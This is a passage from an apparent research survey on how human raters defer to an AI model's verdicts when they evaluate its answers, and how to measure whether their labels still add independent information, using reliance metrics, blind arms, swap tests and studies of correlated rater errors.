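A switch fraction of 0.60 describes what the rater did, but not whether it was a good idea. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split it into two measures according to whether the AI was right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's verdict, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. In the example it is 12 / 18 = 0.67.
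- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person sticks to the first verdict, out of those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. In the example it is 6 / 12 = 0.50.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

Each measure is easy to misread on its own. A rater who never switches to the AI's answer has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1, and a rater who always switches has a perfect relative AI reliance of 1. A rater who switches on a random 30% of disagreements has a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.70. The two measures add up to 1 in all three cases, so a sum above 1 is a rough sign that the rater switches more readily when the AI is right. The sum for the rater in the example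 is 1.17.

This changes the interpretation of one of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. People in their experiment judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%, which means they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time. These rates are so close that people probably couldn't tell right advice from wrong and just didn't switch very often, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People who also saw explanations switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, which looks more like a real ability to tell them apart.

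Reporting both measures also shows trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to adopt right advice than explanations that highlighted features of the case did. They also made people less likely to resist wrong advice than giving no explanation did.

Even a sum well above 1 doesn't prove that a rater checked the AI's answer. Raters who were right at first were probably more confident on average than raters who were wrong, and confident people switch less. Raters could therefore resist wrong advice more often than right advice without checking either.

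Relative self-reliance leaves out mistakes that the rater and the model shared from the start, which is a problem when measuring raters. In the example, the model is wrong on 20 answers, and the rater initially accepts 8 of them. Relative self-reliance counts only the other 12, so it is 6 / 12 = 0.50, while the final error-catch rate counts all 20 and is 6 / 20 = 0.30. If a rater gradually picks up mistaken beliefs from the model, more errors will be shared from the start and drop out of relative self-reliance, which could then stay the same while the rater catches fewer errors.

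The other problem is sample size. A relative self-reliance of 0.50 from 12 items is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.75, and better models will make fewer of the mistakes needed to measure it. Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing items so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although its normal accuracy was 86%. This is a sensible way to estimate both measures, but raters who see mistakes that often may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work.

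### How accuracy can rise while oversight weakens

Before reading the model's defences, the rater in the example marks 74 of the 100 answers correctly, accepting 62 right answers and rejecting 12 wrong ones. After reading them, the rater marks 80 correctly, and the number of answers on which the rater agrees with the model rises from 70 to 88. A company that looked only at these figures would probably conclude that showing raters the defences was a success.

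But the rater now catches only 6 wrong answers, down from 12, and approves 14, up from 8. The share of approved answers that are right has fallen from 89% to 84%.

Accuracy rises anyway because the model is right on most of the disagreements. The rater gains 12 correct answers by switching and loses 6. A rater who gave in on all 30 disagreements would gain 18 and lose 12, and would also finish on 80. The simple deference baseline here is therefore an accuracy of 80, the score for accepting everything. Accuracy can't distinguish a rater who catches 6 of the model's 20 mistakes from one who catches none.

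This also occurs in real studies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, so the effect of explanations on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a case in which people's overall score for following right advice and rejecting wrong advice rose when the AI split its advice into components, even though they overrode wrong advice less often.

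Annotators' agreement with a model can also directly inflate its evaluation scores. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators who saw a model's suggested labels moved strongly towards them, and that the model's unchanged labels then scored significantly higher when tested against the annotators' labels.

Despite this, accuracy is the most common measure in the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It appears in 16 of them, compared with 10 for relative AI reliance and 9 for relative self-reliance. Their review included only studies that measured appropriate reliance in some way, so the two reliance measures are presumably rarer elsewhere.

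The direction of the effect depends on whose verdict the rater follows. In the example, the model defends its own answers, so deferring to it can only lead to more approvals. A separate critic might argue that an answer is wrong, and a rater who deferred to a good critic could catch more errors than they otherwise would. An analysis of rater assistance therefore needs to record the assistant's verdict separately from the overseen model's.

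### Following too often, or on the wrong items

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues against calling reliance appropriate whenever the AI turns out to be right. A person who follows a highly reliable AI on an item it gets wrong may have made a reasonable choice. The usual definition can also lead to contradictions. A person who scores lower with AI help than the AI does alone seems to have followed it too little, but if most of that person's mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, they also seem to have followed it too much.

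Their solution is to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to do so. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's verdict when it differs from the person's own, which is the same as the switch fraction. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always keeping the person's first verdict or always taking the AI's. In the example these score 74 and 80, so the baseline is 80.
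- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the item and both verdicts, and picks whichever verdict is more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

These give two kinds of loss, both as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

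discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose first that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. It would switch on the 18 disagreements where the model is right, keep the rater's verdict on the other 12, and score 92. Its switch fraction would be 18 / 30 = 0.60, the same as the rater's. The reliance loss is therefore 0, and the discrimination loss is (92 − 80) / (92 − 80) = 1. The rater follows the model as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but on so many of the wrong items that the rater scores no better than the model alone.

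In a more realistic case, the available information allows only a rough sorting of the disagreements, say into 15 where the model is right on 13 and 15 where it is right on 5. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the first group only, which gives 62 + 13 + 10 = 85 correct marks and a switch fraction of 0.50. With a switch fraction of 0.60, it would also have to follow the model on 3 items from the second group, and would score 84 on average. The rater's reliance loss is then (85 − 84) / (85 − 80) = 0.2, and the discrimination loss is (84 − 80) / (85 − 80) = 0.8. By this standard the rater follows the model slightly too often, but choosing the wrong items on which to follow it still causes four times as much loss.

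Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If raters behave the same way, telling them to trust the model less would probably not help much, and they would need help spotting which answers are likely to be wrong.

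Asking raters for a first answer may change the deference it is supposed to measure. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Another reanalysis found that people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away.

The framework's benchmark is hard to estimate when every item is different, as pieces of text are. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound that treats the outcomes in the data as fully predictable, like the score of 92 above, which probably understates people's discrimination. They also checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate. In a third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their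 verdicts. Both losses are fractions of that small gain, so they would become unstable for raters who oversee a much stronger model. The framework also covers only choices between the person's verdict and the AI's, so it doesn't apply to ratings where the rater can compromise between the two.

All of the measures that separate right advice from wrong advice also need gold labels, which exist for some factual questions but not for a choice between two poems or two styles of explanation. A majority vote among people who haven't seen the AI's view is a possible substitute. For their baseline, Schroeder and colleagues counted a theme as present if at least three of five unassisted annotators had chosen it. But their annotators showed only low to medium agreement on many themes, so an annotator who departed from the majority wasn't necessarily mistaken. For matters of taste, a company can still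 compute a switch fraction, but it can't tell from it whether the AI has talked raters out of their real preferences or helped them notice something they care about.

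## How can one tell whether raters still add information of their own?

A company that has only its raters' final labels can still test whether those labels contain information that the model's own verdicts don't, even though it can't calculate a weight of advice or a switch fraction. Most of these tests need gold labels for some items, and some also require the company to change what it shows raters.

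### What it means to add information

A rater adds information if the label helps to predict the right answer even for someone who already knows the model's verdict. The standard measure of this is conditional mutual information. Write T for the truth, V for the model's verdict and L for the rater's label. Then

I(T; L | V) = Σ P(t, l, v) × log₂ [ P(t, l | v) / (P(t | v) × P(l | v)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of truth, label and verdict. If a rater only copies, the label depends on the verdict and nothing else, so the fraction in square brackets is always 1 and the total is zero. The total is also zero for a rater who copies half of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, because neither habit depends on the truth.

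The rater in the previous section's example marked 100 answers before and after reading the model's defences. Of these answers, 80 were right. The model maintained that all 100 were right, so its verdicts don't help to find the 20 wrong ones, and the uncertainty about whether each answer is right remains 0.72 bits. The rater's first marks removed 0.072 bits of this uncertainty, and the final marks removed 0.046. Reading the defences made the rater more accurate, but the marks then provided over a third less information about which answers were right.

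A rater's rate of agreement with the model doesn't measure how much information the rater adds. Suppose an expert marks the same 100 answers, accepting the 80 that are right and rejecting the 20 that are wrong. The expert agrees with the model 80% of the time. So does a rater who rejects 20 answers at random, even though the expert's labels remove all uncertainty about which answers are right and the random rater's labels remove none.

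Agreement between raters is no better as a test, because raters who all copy the same model agree perfectly. Raters who think hard may also disagree a lot. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts using a shared rubric. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was applying a coherent clinical approach, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. A study of three people can't show how common this is, but it does show that raters with low agreement aren't necessarily producing noise.

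Comparing a person's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't show whether the person adds information, because someone can be less accurate overall and still have information the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. But the doctors' decisions helped predict which patients needed a hospital bed, even after accounting for the score's nine inputs.

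### Hiding the verdict, or randomising it

The most direct test is a blind arm, a random share of the ratings in which the rater doesn't see the AI's view. If blind raters accept 70% of a model's answers and raters who read the AI's critique accept 88%, the critique caused the difference, apart from chance. With gold labels, the company can also compare how often each group catches errors, which shows whether the critique made the labels better or worse.

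A blind arm is easy to set up for critiques and suggested ratings, but harder when the response itself contains the verdict. If a question has fixed options, blind raters can answer it themselves and the company can compare their choices with the model's, but there is no equivalent for an essay. Blind raters may also guess what the model would say, or ask a chatbot. Individual accuracy ranged from 50% to 90% in Recchia and colleagues' ten-person blind arm, so a blind arm needs to be reasonably large.

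Another option is to randomise the verdict. The company takes two-option questions with gold labels and tosses a coin to decide whether the AI argues for the right option or the wrong one. Suppose that raters choose the right option 90% of the time when the AI argues for it, and 45% of the time when the AI argues against it. A simple regression can separate the influence of the truth from that of the verdict. Code one option as 1 and the other as −1, and fit

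L = bT + cV

The average of L × T is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 when the verdict is right, and 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 when it is wrong. So b + c = 0.80 and b − c = −0.10, which gives b = 0.35 and c = 0.45. These labels depend somewhat more on the AI's verdict than on the truth. A rater who always copied the verdict would have b = 0 and c = 1, and one who always knew the answer would have b = 1 and c = 0.

This test's main weakness is that the wrong verdicts are artificial. Recchia and colleagues note that a model may not argue effectively for an answer it wouldn't have chosen, especially if its training rewarded truthfulness. Raters might then catch the planted errors and still miss the model's real ones. Frequent errors may also make raters unusually suspicious.

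One can run the same regression on ordinary data, where the model sometimes makes its own mistakes, but then c no longer measures deference. If a question has a tempting wrong answer, the raters and the model may both choose it, so the labels would follow the verdicts even if no rater had seen them. Running the regression on a blind arm as well gives a value of c without any deference, and the difference between the two values is a reasonable estimate of the AI's influence.

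### Swapping labels between similar items

Alur and colleagues designed a test that needs no experiment, only gold labels. They used it on medical decisions, but it could be adapted to ratings as follows:

1. Pair up items on which the model gave the same verdict with about the same confidence.
2. In each pair, swap the rater's two labels with probability one half. Repeat this many times to create many artificial datasets.
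3. Count how often an artificial dataset matches the gold labels at least as well as the real one. This share is approximately the p-value.

If a rater only copies the model's verdict, swapping the rater's labels within a pair makes no difference to accuracy on average, because both items had the same verdict. Swapping lowers accuracy on average only if the rater knew something about the particular items. Suppose there are 20 pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, and the rater accepted one and rejected the other. If the rater accepted the right answer in 15 of them, random swapping would do at least as well only about 2% of the time.

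A low p-value shows that the rater added something but not how much. A high one may just mean that the model made too few mistakes for the test to detect a contribution. The pairs also have to be similar in the relevant ways, such as difficulty. If the model is equally confident about an easy question and a hard one, a rater who merely accepts answers to easy questions will appear to have knowledge of their own.

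The choice of what to match on determines which information counts as the raters' own. If cases are matched on the verdict alone, raters get credit for any mistake they catch, including those the model would have noticed on a second look. Matching on everything the model could read is a stricter test, because it credits raters only for outside knowledge, such as what they found in a dictionary. This test is hard to apply to text because two prompts are rarely alike.

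*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapted the test to college advisers, to ask whether their choices of action predicted students' later outcomes in ways that the administrative data couldn't explain. The test didn't require a record of the risk scores, which the study lacked, so a company could try it on old labels even if nobody logged what the AI had shown to raters. However, the gold labels would have to come from people who hadn't read the same critiques, because deference shared by the two groups would otherwise look like knowledge.

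### Comparing raters with simple deference

The simple deference baseline, which equals the model's own accuracy, is a useful standard because a company can reach it without paying raters. But a score at or below it doesn't prove that the labels are worthless. The rater in the example scored exactly 80%, the same as the baseline, and the final marks still contained some information.

Items where the model is wrong are more revealing, because a rater who simply defers scores zero on them. They are also where the company most needs a person's judgment. The error-catch rate is meaningful only alongside the rate at which the rater rejects right answers, because someone who rejects a random 30% of all answers will catch about 30% of the errors. The rater in the example rejected 30% of the wrong answers and only 7.5% of the right ones, which is better than chance.

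As with relative self-reliance, it is hard to find enough wrong answers. If the true error-catch rate is 30%, a sample of 100 wrong answers estimates it to within about 9 percentage points. When the model is right 95% of the time, finding 100 wrong answers takes about 2,000 gold-labelled items.

Beating the baseline doesn't show that raters can evaluate a model's arguments either. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model did better than people working alone or the model alone on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Participants said they had asked the model for specific facts and cross-examined it, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that these strategies had helped.

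Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a pattern that doesn't fit this explanation very well. On MMLU, people who got the question right had sent fewer messages:

| Data | Messages when right | Messages when wrong | Change in odds of being right per extra message |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.5 | 5.6 | −7% |
| MMLU, replication | 3.6 | 5.8 | −15% |
| QuALITY, original | 4.5 | 4.5 | none detected |
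| QuALITY, replication | 4.4 | 4.6 | none detected |

People were also less likely to be right on MMLU if they had reset the conversation, which was one way to cross-examine the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simpler strategy of relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

A person who defers to the model only on questions they can't answer can score higher than either would alone. Suppose the model is right on 75% of four-option questions, and a person knows 30% of the answers, with no connection between what the person knows and where the model goes wrong. Alone, the person guesses on the rest and scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%. Deferring on the rest instead gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%. The person beats the model by 7.5 points without having found a flaw in anything it wrote. If the model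 already knew everything the person knows, the same strategy would score 75%, no better than the model alone.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern could appear even if cross-examination helped. The explanation also doesn't cover QuALITY, where Recchia and colleagues think people and models may have had complementary skills. In their own experiments, on questions that few participants could answer unaided, people with access to a model did no better than the model alone.

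Someone who follows this strategy adds information and would pass every test described so far. In the arithmetic above, they catch 30% of the model's errors. But the information comes from their existing knowledge, and a newer model will probably have more of that knowledge. To find out whether raters can also catch errors when they don't know the answer, a company could ask them to answer each question first, then look only at the questions they couldn't answer. If they reject the model's wrong answers to those questions no more often than its right ones, they are probably just deferring.

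### Testing without gold labels

Matters of taste have no gold labels, so for these a company can use the method by Zhang and colleagues, which scores raters on how much they agree with each other beyond what a chatbot's labels predict. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a second rater on the same question, and loses a point if their answer matches the second rater's answer to a different question on which the chatbot gave the same label. A rater who copies the chatbot gains and loses points equally often, so the points cancel out.

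One test of this method used 10,461 pairwise comparisons of AI responses, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. GPT-4's labels initially shared more information with the human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. A company that looked only at agreement might have concluded that GPT-4 was the best rater. Once a second, separate set of GPT-4 labels was accounted for, the human raters' labels shared more information with each other than with GPT-4's.

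Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real raters with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. With their method, a real rater scored above a simulated one about 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for four other methods. This is accurate enough to spot a problem in a pool of raters but not to dismiss individuals, because some real raters scored below the average simulated one.

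The method has three limitations that matter for measuring deference:

- The company has to guess which model the raters are copying. If it collects labels from a different model, copying can still look like independent agreement.
- The guarantee that holds in practice covers raters who give their own answer on some questions and copy or guess on the others. A rater who reads a critique and partly changes their mind does neither. Covering such blends takes stronger assumptions, which the data didn't support.
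- The score rewards only information that raters share, so a rater with rare expertise could get a low score.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Companies often collect several labels for each item and average them or take a majority vote. This works well if the raters' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that n raters each make errors with variance s², and that any two raters' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

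(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With m fully independent raters it would be s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine raters with r = 0.5 therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Hiring more raters barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Three raters count as | Nine raters count as | Upper limit |
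|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Deference to the model can make raters' errors correlated. Suppose that each rater copies the model on a random 70% of items and judges the rest independently, and that the raters and the model all have the same error rate. Two raters both copy the model on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items, so the correlation r between their errors is 0.49. If all the raters copy on the same 70% of items, perhaps because those are the hard ones, r is 0.7 and nine raters count as only 1.4 independent raters. The raters would also agree with each other more than before, which a company might well take as a sign of quality.

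Raters can share errors for reasons other than deference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift what a whole group of raters rewards. They point out that averaging doesn't remove a shift in the same direction, even if the raters' errors are otherwise independent. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but don't measure any such shift. Because other causes are possible, a high correlation between raters isn't proof of deference. Comparing it with the correlation in a blind arm would help to tell the causes apart.

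There don't seem to be published figures for r among raters in a production pipeline. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports figures for juries of AI models rather than humans, but they illustrate the effect. Each jury was one model sampled several times, with a majority vote on which of two responses was better. On a deliberately tricky benchmark, the error correlation was 0.94–0.97 for models from the Qwen3 family and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five Qwen3 jurors would count as about 1.0 independent jurors, and five MiniMax jurors as about 1.3–1.4.

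Going from one juror to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this isn't very informative, because majority voting doesn't help a juror who is usually wrong, even when the votes are independent. Predictions of jury accuracy on the same benchmark are better evidence. They were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and by 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independence would predict. People presumably differ from each other more than repeated samples of one model do, so r should be lower for raters who work alone.

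### Raters who secretly use chatbots

A blind arm works only if its raters don't consult an AI on their own. If they do, their ratings will look similar to the exposed group's, and the company may conclude that its critiques have little influence when both groups are deferring.

How often raters use a language model to help write their answers depends heavily on where they are recruited. Veselovsky and colleagues' high estimate from 2023 came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones on two platforms in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific had written at least one answer with a language model's help, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no use. These figures come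 from groups of about 50 people and rest on indirect signs, but the Prolific result fits the low rate that Sehgal and colleagues found there.

Fully automated agents, which complete a whole task without a person, still seem to be rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and very few on nearly all the other platforms. The flagged responses were of such low quality that they probably came from older scripted bots. Agents may become more common because they are now cheap. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity for each survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check caught all of them. The agents differed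 most clearly from human participants in what they wrote. Agents would probably be harder to detect in rating work, because a preference label is a click and leaves no text to analyse.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) offers some direct evidence that contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models use AI to do the work. One contractor told Cox that people get caught all the time, and another shared what they presented as their own termination letter. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection tools because these are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that it bans the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it catches. This evidence doesn't show how often contractors use AI. Most of the signs apply to written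 comments, so contractors who use a chatbot only to choose between two responses are probably less likely to be caught.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random labels contain no information, but conditional mutual information would be high for deliberately reversed labels, even though they push training in the wrong direction. A company should therefore also check that its raters prefer better responses to worse ones.

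### Raters with no settled opinion

Labels can also lack information because the rater had no view to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels are like answers to opinion polls on subjects that people have never thought about. They distinguish these non-attitudes from preferences that a rater makes up on the spot, from mistakes such as misreading the task, and from genuine preferences. They propose four checks on whether a rater has a stable view:

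- Does the rater give the same item a similar rating at different times?
- Does the rating stay similar if the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- Does the order in which the options appear make a difference?
- Does the rater take consistent positions on different items that involve the same value?

They applied versions of the first two to public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100, and counted a rater as inconsistent when their ratings of two similar items differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, raters were inconsistent on 20% of pairs of very similar items. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, they were inconsistent on 36% of pairs, although those pairs were less alike. One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100, and gave a reworded version 0.

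In 44 of the PRISM cases, a rater gave different scores to identical responses to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In one case, a rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most labels are non-attitudes. The classification relies on the researchers' judgment of which responses a person could reasonably have an opinion about.

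Rater inconsistency affects the final labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. The inconsistent raters may sincerely see less harm in these prompts but rate them less steadily, and Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

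A rater with no opinion is probably easy to influence, since they have nothing to weigh against the AI's verdict. But copying the AI hides their inconsistency, and a rater who always copies it will pass all four checks as long as the model itself is consistent. A company that shows everyone the AI's view and removes inconsistent raters could therefore end up keeping the most deferential ones, so it would be safer to run these checks on ratings from a blind arm.

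## How far do people follow an AI's answer when they must judge it?

In advice experiments, people usually stick too closely to their own first opinion, which suggests that raters will give a model's answer too little weight. Studies of automation suggest the opposite, because people tend to accept a machine's output without looking for signs that it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that this automation bias gets worse when people have a lot to keep in mind, as raters with long answers and short time limits presumably do. More recently, Shaw and Nave have used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with very little scrutiny.

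Both predictions can be true of the same person. Suppose a rater moves 40% of the way to the model's answer on every item, when 60% would give the most accurate ratings. This rater relies too little on the model overall, but still moves towards its wrong answers. To learn which mistake matters more in rating, we need to know how people respond when the model is wrong, as well as how much weight they give it on average.

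### How much weight people give an AI

Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited over 1,100 people online for experiments on the effect of calling an adviser an AI. In the main experiments, people dated paintings, recognised American cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes. They answered on a slider, saw some advice and answered again. An icon showed either a computer or a person as the source, but the advice was the same in both cases and came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. The researchers told everyone that the advice was 80% accurate. The table shows how often people noticeably moved the slider after seeing it.

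| Task | Moved after "AI" advice | Moved after "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Cities | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Incomes | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Sarcasm | 34.0% | 39.8% |

Participants mostly expected an AI to be better than the average person at the first three tasks and worse at sarcasm, and they moved more often for whichever adviser they expected to be better. Once they had decided to move, the icon made no detectable difference to how far they went. (These figures aren't switch fractions, because someone can move a slider without changing their verdict.)

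In the same project, 37 dermatologists decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with advice from a real AI. They moved the slider on only 30% of the images. Their accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, but would have reached 83% if they had always accepted the AI's verdict. Research on advice predicts this pattern.

The students in Zhang's ChatGPT experiment also gave the AI's advice too little weight on average (0.37, when 0.61 would have been best). They answered 2,828 questions on 25 academic subjects and saw the correct answer after each one. Calling the adviser an "expert" rather than an "AI chatbot" made no clear difference to the weight, and neither did adding a written justification to the advice.

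Inconsistency worsened the students' scores more than twice as much as giving the advice too little weight on average. Zhang scored their probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, so lower is better. The students scored 0.673. If they had applied their average weight to every question, they would have scored 0.588, and raising that uniform weight to 0.61 would have lowered the score to 0.556. Some of the loss from inconsistency came from how they spread probability over the other options, but Zhang attributes more of it to students ignoring the advice on some questions and trusting it far too much on others. They were also poor at judging when to distrust it. When a student gave the adviser's answer a probability below 10%, it was right 42% of the time.

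In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, where students in Osaka estimated how much of a news article a human had written, the usual discounting disappeared when the advice came from GPT-4:

| Source of advice | When | Average weight of advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Other students | 2023–24 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
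| Linguists | 2025 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The students' own first estimates scored around 0.70, so the advice was about as accurate as their own opinion, and a weight near 0.5 would be sensible if the errors were equally large. The students discounted each other's advice, as people in laboratories normally do, but gave ChatGPT's advice half of the weight or more. They gave linguists more weight than ChatGPT in the same year, although the linguists' estimates were, if anything, slightly worse. Fu and Hanaki didn't pay the linguists for accuracy, so this isn't a fair test of their ability. The weight on ChatGPT was lower in 2025 than in the earlier sessions. Students may have become more sceptical of AI detection by then, but the drop could also be due to the different group of students or a slight change in procedure.

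All of these people had one adviser, but a company could also show raters verdicts or critiques from several AIs, and raters might take agreement between them as strong evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on predicting incomes, reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o turned its reasoning into a short explanation. People with a small panel were more accurate than people with a single AI, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further. People relied too much on the AIs when they strongly agreed. One dissenting AI made people less inclined to follow the majority, while wide disagreement mostly confused them.

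### Questions without a right answer

Moral dilemmas have no gold labels, and people seem to follow AI advice on them very readily.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Beforehand, each person read a recommendation for or against pushing. Some recommendations came with an argument and some were a bare verdict. The percentages below are the people who thought that pushing was right:

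| Adviser, as described | Argument given? | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The recommendation changed the share of people giving a particular answer by 43 to 59 percentage points, and the argument had no detectable additional effect. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that gets them out of a difficult choice. They analysed only people who could correctly recall the advice, which may well exaggerate its influence, since people who had ignored it were probably more likely to forget it. The experiment dates from May 2023 and used answers that ChatGPT gave in its first weeks. ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

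Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. People answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. In an experiment with 189 people, those who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. It didn't matter whether they thought the advice came from GPT-4o or someone with a PhD in philosophy.

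Landes and colleagues then tested whether an AI's record affects how far people follow it. They had 490 people first ask an AI about everyday problems. It gave half of them useful answers and the other half terrible ones. For example, it told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People who got terrible answers rated the AI far lower. But when it later gave them sensible-looking advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma, they moved towards that advice about as much as people who had seen only good answers.

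In the last experiment, with 663 people, the AI always recommended the selfish option. A recommendation accompanied only by a neutral restatement of the dilemma moved people about 7 points towards that option, and adding good reasons made no detectable difference. Absurd reasons (e.g. that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated) moved people about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it.

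Following a bare recommendation is fairly direct evidence of deference rather than persuasion, because the recommendation gives no reasons. Reasons could still matter, since the good ones here mostly explained why an extra $100 would be useful, which people presumably already knew. Still, a rater who checks answers this way would catch gibberish but miss a plausible mistake.

Both sets of experiments also suggest that raters' stated trust in a model is a poor measure of their deference to it. In the trolley experiment, people who followed ChatGPT's advice attributed less moral authority to it than others did to the human advisor, yet people followed ChatGPT and the human equally often.

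### Questioning the model

The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues more closely resemble a rater's job. People judged a language model's answers to factual questions they mostly couldn't answer themselves, and they knew the model was usually but not always right.

Study 1 involved 192 people from Prolific. Each got four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, and went through these steps:

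1. The person chooses an answer and says how likely it is to be right.
2. Half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.
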